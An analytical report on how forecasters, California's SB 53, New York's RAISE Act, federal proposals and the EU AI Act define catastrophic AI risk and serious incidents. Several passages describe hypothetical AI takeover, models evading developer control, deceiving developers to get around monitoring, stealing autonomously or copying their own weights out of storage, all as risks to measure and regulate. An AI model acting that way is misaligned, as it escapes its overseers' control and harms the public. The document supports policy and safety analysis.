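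The wording also makes it impossible to tell how likely respondents thought extinction was. Someone who gave extinction 1% and permanent disempowerment 4% would answer 5%, and so would someone who gave extinction 5% and disempowerment 0%, so it is wrong to call the result "a 5% chance of human extinction". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers objected to the survey's funding and the framing of its questions.

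In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people prominent in AI safety, answered a similar survey question. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the median that AI Impacts found for the next 100 years. The small differences in wording can explain little of this gap. Most of it probably comes from who answered, since people who think the risk is high are more likely to work on it, though more than two years of AI progress may also have raised the estimates.

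### Cut-offs for death and collapse

For its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute turned catastrophe and extinction into population counts. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of all humans died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, so nobody had to wait for the last death. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the tournament brought the experts and superforecasters together. Their median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

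| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The definition and the choice of forecasters affected the estimate about equally. Switching definitions changed it by a factor of four to six, and switching forecasters changed it by a factor of six to eight.

The 10% cut-off means more than 800 million deaths at today's population. That would be the worst disaster in history, but over seven billion people might survive and recover, so the cut-off is too broad for measuring lost value. The extinction cut-off is too narrow because it excludes an AI takeover that leaves a million people alive with no say in anything.

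In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and tried to write a question closer to existential catastrophe. The question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted extinction and two forms of collapse. In one, world output stays below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level. In the other, the human population stays below one million. Either collapse had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

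Even with these numbers, no judge could settle the question in 2100 unless humanity was already extinct, because a population that had collapsed to 500,000 would have to stay collapsed for another million years. The definition still requires permanence, so it has the same problem that a measurable stand-in is supposed to solve.

It also excludes outcomes that people who study AI usually want to include. One reader of the study described AI systems violently taking over the world and killing billions but leaving a reasonable number of people alive. If more than a million people survive and the AI systems keep the economy running, the study would not count this as an existential catastrophe. The output test is especially weak here because an economy run by AI for its own purposes could be larger than today's.

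The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a median of 20%, and the "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The institute had chosen the two groups because they disagreed, so this gap does not show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. When the institute asked instead about more than 60% of humans dying within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned median rose to 32% and the sceptical median to 1%. The change in wording had a proportionally much larger effect on the sceptics, who seem to have found near-total death or endless collapse especially hard to believe.

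The groups' forecasts were closest on a question about the next thousand years. Any of three outcomes counted: extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population caused by AI systems with the wrong goals, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the period and the outcomes, so the result does not show which change mattered more. The sceptics did expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world much later, with a median date of 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group.

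Self-rated well-being is a closer measure of value than the number of deaths. But people who had permanently lost control of their society might still rate their lives at 8 out of 10, while people in a poor but free society that was steadily recovering might rate theirs at 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges a similar problem with its definition of "AI takeover", which may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

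### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This makes the effect of a definition easier to see. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about both a small harm and a very large one, according to its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

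| AI-caused event by 2050 | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, if AI progress is slow | 1% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |

The same experts gave these estimates for the same deadline, so almost all of the difference between 62% and the lower figures comes from the size of the event. Estimates also vary by group. Superforecasters gave 70% for the smaller event, and the public gave 35%.

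The smaller event is a very weak indicator of lost value. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, and the world usually recovers from such events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the panel's previous wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. This is consistent with a 62% chance of a deadly or costly event, because the harm question counts harm without subtracting benefits.

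A harm threshold must also specify which causes count. For the larger event, LEAP asked about deaths directly caused by AI and, separately, about deaths from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others treated those dangers as separate from AI. Two people who expect the same wars and pandemics could therefore give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe.

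*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also included harms that nobody can count. In late 2025 the researchers asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The severity scale from MIT FutureTech, the research group involved, puts "authoritarian lock-in" at the same top level as a million deaths. If an outcome caused several types of harm, experts had to use the most severe level that any of them reached.

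The MIT study's experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. LEAP's forecasts are much lower, and this time lower thresholds in the MIT study can't fully explain the difference, because LEAP's smaller event requires only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this suggests a probability of roughly 16% by that year. Eighteen risks of over 10% each would give a combined probability close to 16% only if they nearly always occurred together.

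The intangible harms may account for some of the gap, since LEAP did not count them. The MIT experts also imagined a world without extra safeguards and rated broad risks such as "competitive dynamics" instead of a single event. Differences between the two groups of respondents may explain the rest. Measuring exactly how much each factor contributed would require the same people to answer both sets of questions.

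Dollar thresholds are the easiest to pass without much lasting loss. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has an even lower threshold, requiring at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage. Forecasters on the site put the probability at 80%. This is higher than LEAP's figure despite the earlier deadline, which is unsurprising because the damage can be a hundred times smaller.

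"Damage" also needs a definition. A commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post comparing forecasting questions, pointed out that technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular. The post's author replied that most of the questions exclude such market falls, but found two that don't explicitly exclude them. One of the two is about a million deaths or $1 trillion of damage before 2070. Read literally, it might resolve as yes because of a fall in share prices alone.

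### Grading severity and persistence

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for behaviour such as deception. It proposes a scale for loss of control that records both severity and persistence, rather than reducing them to one yes-or-no question. Severity means how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence means how difficult it is to stop the harm from continuing.

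The forecasters wanted a scale because existing definitions disagree about whether a loss of control must be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report* treats control as lost only if there is no clear path to regaining it, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. An AI system that escaped control for a week could count as a loss of control under the code but not under the report.

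The scale has three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than the threshold US agencies use to identify events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundaries between the degrees are not exact.

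In principle, rating persistence as well as severity keeps the part of an outcome-based definition that a death toll leaves out. An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers, where nobody could remove it, would rank high on persistence even if it had done little harm so far. In practice, Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence when they placed twelve scenarios from the literature on the scale. By that measure, the copied system would rank low on both until it caused economic damage. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, so the scale does not cover a slow loss of human influence.

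The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a five-level scale that depends less on cost. At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but people can still intervene and change course. At level 4, they may start to lose that ability, for example because a system is hiding what it does and working against the safeguards. The institute's researchers designed the levels to show policymakers when to act, so an event can reach level 4 before it has killed anyone.

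That makes the scale better at detecting a nonviolent takeover, but also more prone to false alarms. Until someone tries to reverse a situation, experts can only give opinions on whether people still could. A forecaster could base a question on level 4 only if a named body promised to publish its rating.

### Where the stand-ins fail

Four hypothetical cases show how the main questions differ. In the first, a plague made with AI kills 15% of humanity, and the world recovers within thirty years. In the second, AI systems take permanent control without killing anyone, and people lose nearly all of the future they could have had. In the third, a takeover kills 60% of humanity and leaves the rest permanently powerless. In the fourth, an AI error shuts down payment systems and costs $120 billion.

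| Question | Plague | Bloodless takeover | Violent takeover | Payments failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion (LEAP) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A million deaths, $100 billion or vast intangible harm (MIT) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10% of people die in five years (LEAP and the 2022 tournament) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction or a million-year collapse (Rosenberg and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
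| Most expected value lost (Greaves) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the first four rows matches the last. The low thresholds count too many events. This is tolerable for testing forecasters, because frequent events soon show who is accurate, but it's a serious fault in a headline about existential risk. The 10% threshold does fairly well for sudden violence. The strictest definition avoids false alarms but misses both takeovers, so it would be a bad choice for anyone who mainly fears a loss of control.

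A forecaster who cares about lost value can ask separately for the chance of an observable event and the chance that such an event would destroy most of the future's value, as Carlsmith's premises allow. Judges can score the first forecast, and readers with other values can replace the second with their own. This works for the plague and the violent takeover. The bloodless takeover needs a different kind of question, because there may be no event to observe.

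Forecasters could let a panel vote on whether an outcome has occurred. For its question about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, LEAP asks whether more than half of its own panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Forecasters could similarly ask whether a panel will agree that people have lost control of AI. They would then be predicting an opinion, which is easy to confuse with predicting the event. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out an error of this kind. A panel could also be deceived or pressured by the systems it was judging, so a vote that people were still in control would be weakest as evidence if they had in fact lost control.

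## How California, New York and proposed federal laws define catastrophic risk

The forecasters' questions about harm depend mainly on how many people die or how much damage AI does. California's SB 53 also sets a condition on what the AI model does. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

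Most of the law's duties depend on this definition. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, usually every three months. These duties don't apply to dangers outside the definition, however serious.

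### Risk, contribution and harm

Because the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before anybody is hurt. The word "foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes those too remote or slight to matter. The law defines neither word and sets no probability threshold. A company that estimates a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to thousands of deaths has to decide for itself whether that risk is material.

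The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called SB 53's definition "vague and overreaching" and warned that whistleblowers and regulators could interpret it as they liked. Its letter appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the floor vote. The group overstates the problem, since the definition sets numerical thresholds for deaths and damage, and it attacks a standard of "materially likely" harm that is not in the enacted definition. But its complaint about vagueness is fair for the word "material", which the enacted definition does use.

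The risk has to come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage covers the danger that thieves will copy a model from the company's computers and misuse it. Development and use cover models that are never released to the public. Deployment means making a model available to others, so harm done by a customer can also count.

The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only cause or even the main one. In a poison gas attack, the attackers, a careless chemical supplier and an AI model might all contribute materially, but a model that only corrected the spelling in the attackers' manifesto would not. Many real cases would fall between these, and a regulator would have to judge how much the model's help had mattered.

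The natural reading of the human threshold adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The law does not define a serious injury. Property can be "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data can count as well as destroyed buildings. A fall in share prices does not count, because the law excludes any loss in the value of equity. This exclusion avoids the problem with the forecasting questions that a stock market fall might have resolved as yes.

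It is less clear whether other economic losses count. Suppose a week-long blackout ruins $200 million of equipment and costs businesses $5 billion in sales. Lost sales are not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property", so the blackout might fall far short of the dollar threshold. An earlier version of the bill counted damage to "rights in money or property", which sounds broader. Neither version counted political harms, such as people losing their say in how society is run.

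The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. Suppose a model acting without supervision stole $20 million from each of 60 banks over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The July 2025 version of the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so the thefts would have counted together. The enacted law keeps only "a single incident" and does not define it. A developer could argue that the thefts were 60 separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

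### What the model has to be doing

Even a loss of thousands of lives counts only if the model does one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

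The weapons clause covers human attackers who use a model as an adviser, but not conventional explosives or help below expert level.

By contrast, SB 53's clause on cyberattacks and crimes covers a model that acts on its own, but not one that a criminal supervises at each step. The clause also leaves intent unclear. A person who kills someone by an honest mistake has not committed murder, but it is hard to say what would count as an honest mistake by a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with this by specifying a human "with the requisite mental state". SB 53 has no such phrase, so a regulator would have to decide how much intent to assume.

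The clause on evading control is the most open-ended of the three, because it does not specify what the model must do after it escapes. It is also the only one that clearly covers accidents. The law does not define evading control, and the Chamber of Progress complained that the clause was highly abstract and lacked technical criteria.

The following imaginary cases all involve a frontier model, and all exceed the threshold of 50 deaths:

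| Event | Deaths | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A model used by hospitals recommends the wrong dose of a common drug | 5,000 | No |
| Attackers build a truck bomb with a model's advice | 300 | No |
| A hacker who approves each step uses a model to shut down hospitals | 200 | No |
| A model carries out the same attack with no meaningful supervision | 200 | Yes |
| A model that has escaped its developer's control accidentally causes a blackout | 60 | Yes |

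The drug error kills more people than the other four events combined, but it would not qualify even if it killed five million. The model made no weapon and evaded nobody's control, and a doctor who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder or assault. The definition therefore applies its death threshold only to events that involve a listed kind of conduct.

The legislators listed these items because each is a capability that used to require expert knowledge, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A search engine might lead somebody to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine the information and guide the person through making a new one. The committee was following the advice of a group of experts appointed by the governor, who had recommended concentrating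 on marginal risk, the risk added beyond that of older technology such as search engines.

This explains the weapons clause well, but not why a cyberattack has to be unsupervised, since a novice who directs a skilled AI hacker gains the same expert ability. The version of the bill that the committee described in July covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. By September the list had become narrower, but the committee's explanation was almost the same.

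### The three exclusions

The law also excludes some risks that pass all these tests. One exclusion covers information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. For example, a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a page from a chemistry textbook. However, a developer cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

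The definition is hard to apply when a model gathers steps from forty published papers, puts them in order and corrects the mistakes, because the resulting instructions were not public even though every fact in them was. The committee's comparison with a search engine suggests that such help should count, though a developer could still argue about what "substantially similar" means.

The definition also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully use a frontier model to plan a strike, the risk is excluded however many people the strike might kill. The law has no such exclusion for state or foreign governments. People who disagree about whether a strike was lawful will also disagree about whether the exclusion applies.

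The last exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if an airliner's control software fails and the model was only translating announcements for passengers, the model's developer is not responsible for a catastrophic risk. The exclusion mostly repeats the material contribution requirement, but it reassures developers whose models become small parts of larger products.

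### Incidents that developers must report

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the amount of harm needed to qualify varies widely among them. The "weights" in the table are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

| Event | Harm required |
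|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass | Harm that results from it |
| A developer loses control of a model | A death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

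A single injury is therefore enough if a developer has lost control of a model, and deception may require no injury at all. The entry for catastrophic risk is less clear. Suppose attackers with expert help from a model release a nerve agent to kill thousands, but only 12 people die. The risk beforehand was catastrophic, but the law does not make clear whether it has "materialized" when the toll is below 50.

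Under California's law, developers don't have to report the theft of a model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. The July 2025 version of the bill covered any such theft. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press article, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, said that people with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag". They object mainly to the timing. If thieves use a stolen model to make a weapon a year later, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until the weapon injures someone, and by then a warning is of little use.

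Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, but if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. Developers can amend their reports later, which partly addresses this concern. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state does not have to review their reports.

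Under SB 53, large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million if they fail to report an incident or publish required information, make false statements, or break their own safety frameworks. The San Francisco Public Press divided that sum by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life, which is misleading because the law sets no penalty for the deaths themselves. A company could in principle follow every rule and still have its model contribute to a disaster.

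The law's whistleblower chapter uses slightly different definitions. It refers to foundation models instead of frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can also raise concerns about one of the developer's smaller models. It also counts a theft of model weights that damages only property as a critical safety incident, which the other chapter does not.

California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law regulates. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so the list of conduct will stay the same until legislators decide on their own to change it. If a new kind of AI disaster falls outside the list, the department has no duty to recommend adding it.

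### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It used the term "critical harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the definition as of June 2024, before later amendments. The table compares that definition with those in two versions of SB 53.

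| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, early July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Incidents | One, or several related cyberattacks | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
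| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure | Model conducts or assists | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Serious or violent felonies that a model commits autonomously | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Unlisted harms | Yes, if similarly severe | No | No |

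The last row shows the largest change. SB 1047 included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, whatever their cause. The 5,000 deaths from the wrong drug dose might well have qualified. Such a clause covers harms that its drafters did not foresee, much as "something unforeseen" does in Bostrom's list of existential risks, but it also means a company cannot be sure in advance what the definition covers.

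That uncertainty would have mattered more under SB 1047, because the bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such ban. It requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't set a standard for how well they must manage them, so the worst consequence of a vague definition is that a company reports more than it needed to.

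Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In the parts of his message that the committee later quoted, he objected to which models the bill covered, not which harms. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of large ones. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He appointed the expert group that later recommended the focus on marginal risk, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on the group's June 2025 report.

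The change from 100 people to 50 came soon afterwards. It appears among the amendments in the committee's analysis of July 16, with the old number struck out. The floor analysis of the September 2 version also gives 50, though the San Francisco Public Press dates the change to September 5.

The committee's analysis gives no reason for the new number. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told Wiener at a hearing that they both believed every life was sacred. "I don't know where you'd get a hundred?" she said. "That seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later said that officials had to make AI companies understand the consequences of large-scale events, and added, "We had to pick a number." Neither remark explains the choice of 50.

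Other changes narrowed the definition. A second analysis under the same title, prepared by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11, attributes them to "opposition concerns". Legislators merged a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, added the exclusions for public information and lawful federal activity, and limited several kinds of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. They also dropped a requirement, added in July, to report when a model first reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds. Both that report and a report of stolen weights would have come before any harm.

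It is hard to find out who wanted which change. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. When the newspaper asked about individual edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer. So there is no public explanation of why "scheme, or course of conduct" was removed, although that may matter more in practice than halving the number of victims required.

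The narrowing did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who wanted the law to focus on a model's danger, not its developer's revenue. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. It wrote in its letter to the committee that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and that without the bill, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. It also said that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required, which suggests that the definition required little that was new from them.

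### New York adopts California's wording

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Like SB 1047, it used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

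Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As a compromise, she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed that she would sign the original and the legislature would then amend it. Much of the new text came from California, but the law kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2027.

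The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines catastrophic risk almost word for word as California's law does. The two laws have the same thresholds, list of conduct and exclusions, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. A risk that qualifies under one will therefore nearly always qualify under the other. Neither law covers the drug error or the truck bomb.

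New York's new wording lowered the threshold from 100 victims to just over 50, so smaller disasters can now count. But it also removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and a broader duty to report incidents. That duty had covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have included the theft of a model's weights before anyone was injured.

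The two states still differ in their procedures. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay its report by putting off a formal conclusion. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states, but New York's rises to $3 million for later violations.

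New York's review of the law could also lead to broader changes. Starting in 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the act. Its recommendations are not limited to the terms that determine which companies the law covers, so the office could propose adding a new kind of conduct to the definition or changing the number of deaths. If legislators agreed, the two states' definitions would begin to differ.

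### Proposals for a federal law

California's Office of Emergency Services may let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York allows the same but requires a copy of each report. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal definition of catastrophic risk could therefore become more important than either state's.

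Congress had not enacted a law defining catastrophic risk by early December 2026. The news outlet Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a kind of harm that California's list mostly leaves out.

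The definition of catastrophic risk matters much more when a law lets the government block models than when it only requires reporting. A definition that is too narrow may force the government to allow a dangerous model, while one that is too broad could let officials keep a useful model off the market because of a remote possibility of harm. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 takes the narrow approach and would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of roughly the size and kind that California's law describes.

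The word "imminent" makes this standard harder to meet than California's. If tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but nobody is known to be trying, the risk is foreseeable and probably material, so a large developer in California would have to assess it. But the risk may not be imminent, in which case the government could not use the power in Anthropic's draft. The higher standard is arguably reasonable because blocking a model burdens its developer and users far more than requiring a report does. But if the government waits until an attack is close, the attackers may already have the model.

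## What counts as a serious incident in EU law and OECD definitions

The wrong drug dose that kills 5,000 hospital patients falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, but under the European Union's AI Act the first death would already make it a serious incident. The Act defines the term in Article 3(49), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these harms:

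- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Any one of these is enough, and the Act does not rank them or set a minimum number of victims. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, counts a condition that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health, so even one hospital admission can qualify. The draft also counts a psychological illness that keeps someone from everyday activities.

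Under the draft, whether property damage is serious depends mainly on whether people can still use the damaged thing as intended. The cost is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a lift bought for €80,000, that is €4,000, whereas California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion.

The standard for infrastructure is higher, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. Under the draft guidance, a disruption may be irreversible if it contaminates soil or water, destroys records that nobody can reconstruct, or disables something like a substation that takes years to replace. This requirement is much weaker than permanence in definitions based on lost value, but it still excludes some very costly events. A week-long national blackout caused by an AI error might not count as irreversible if engineers then restored everything, though somebody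 would almost certainly die and the blackout would qualify for that reason.

Only the clause on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious". Read literally, it covers an AI system's unlawful rejection of a single job applicant because of her ethnicity. Under the Commission's draft, a breach would count only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples include a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds. The Commission argues that without this limit, authorities would receive reports that need no action.

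The narrower reading is sensible, but it adds a condition that is not in the Act, and the draft does not define "large scale" numerically. A court could still prefer the literal reading. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

### Indirect causes

The words "directly or indirectly" cover harms that an AI system causes through someone else's decision. In one of the draft guidance's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on that reading and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. The system's error counts as a cause even though the doctor made the decision.

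An incident meets the draft's test if the harm probably would not have happened in the same form without it. Many events meet this test, because most accidents have several causes and would not have happened if any one had been missing. California's law requires a model to "materially contribute" to the harm, which leaves more room to argue that the model's part was too small to matter.

The Commission counts an event as a serious incident only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or misused in a way its maker could reasonably have foreseen. If a nurse used a recruitment tool to choose a drug dose, any harm to the patient would probably fall outside the definition, however severe.

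Another limit is the word "incident", which the Act does not define. The draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as misclassifications, sudden drops in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. On that description, it is doubtful whether a system that works exactly as planned can cause an incident. This matters for gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any malfunction.

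### Two duties to report

An event can meet the definition without anyone having to report it under the AI Act. The Act contains two reporting duties, which apply to different companies.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, mostly the companies that develop them. These systems include tools for sensitive tasks, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of products such as lifts and toys. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

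The duty has large exceptions where other laws already require reports. Under Article 73, providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the software that recommended the wrong dose is a medical device, its provider would report the 5,000 deaths under medical device law instead. The draft guidance applies the same limit to AI systems that help run electricity and water supplies. Article 73 does not cover systems in cars and aircraft at all.

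Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the Commission, "without undue delay". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the Act sets no deadline in days.

There is also a gap in the wording. Article 3(49) refers to an AI *system*, meaning a product such as a chatbot, while Article 55 concerns the *model* inside it. The Commission acknowledges the gap in its draft guidance and refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The law firm act legal explains in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the code is voluntary but that the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. The code sets a deadline for each type of harm,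 mostly the same as under Article 73:

| Event | Article 73 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", harming people's shared interests in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
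| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods. They start when the provider becomes aware of the incident under Article 73, and when it becomes aware that its model was involved under the code. The code requires a report even if the provider only reasonably suspects a link between its model and the incident.

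The reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm and hardly at all on its size. A company has ten days to report deaths, whether one person died or 10,000. It has less time to report disrupted infrastructure, presumably because the damage may still be spreading and officials may be able to limit it. The number of people affected can shorten the deadline for a widespread infringement, but it doesn't determine whether the infringement is a serious incident.

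The code's cybersecurity entry goes beyond Article 3(49) because it covers the theft of a model's weights, which can happen without hurting anyone. It also covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage. California requires a report of stolen weights only after a death or injury.

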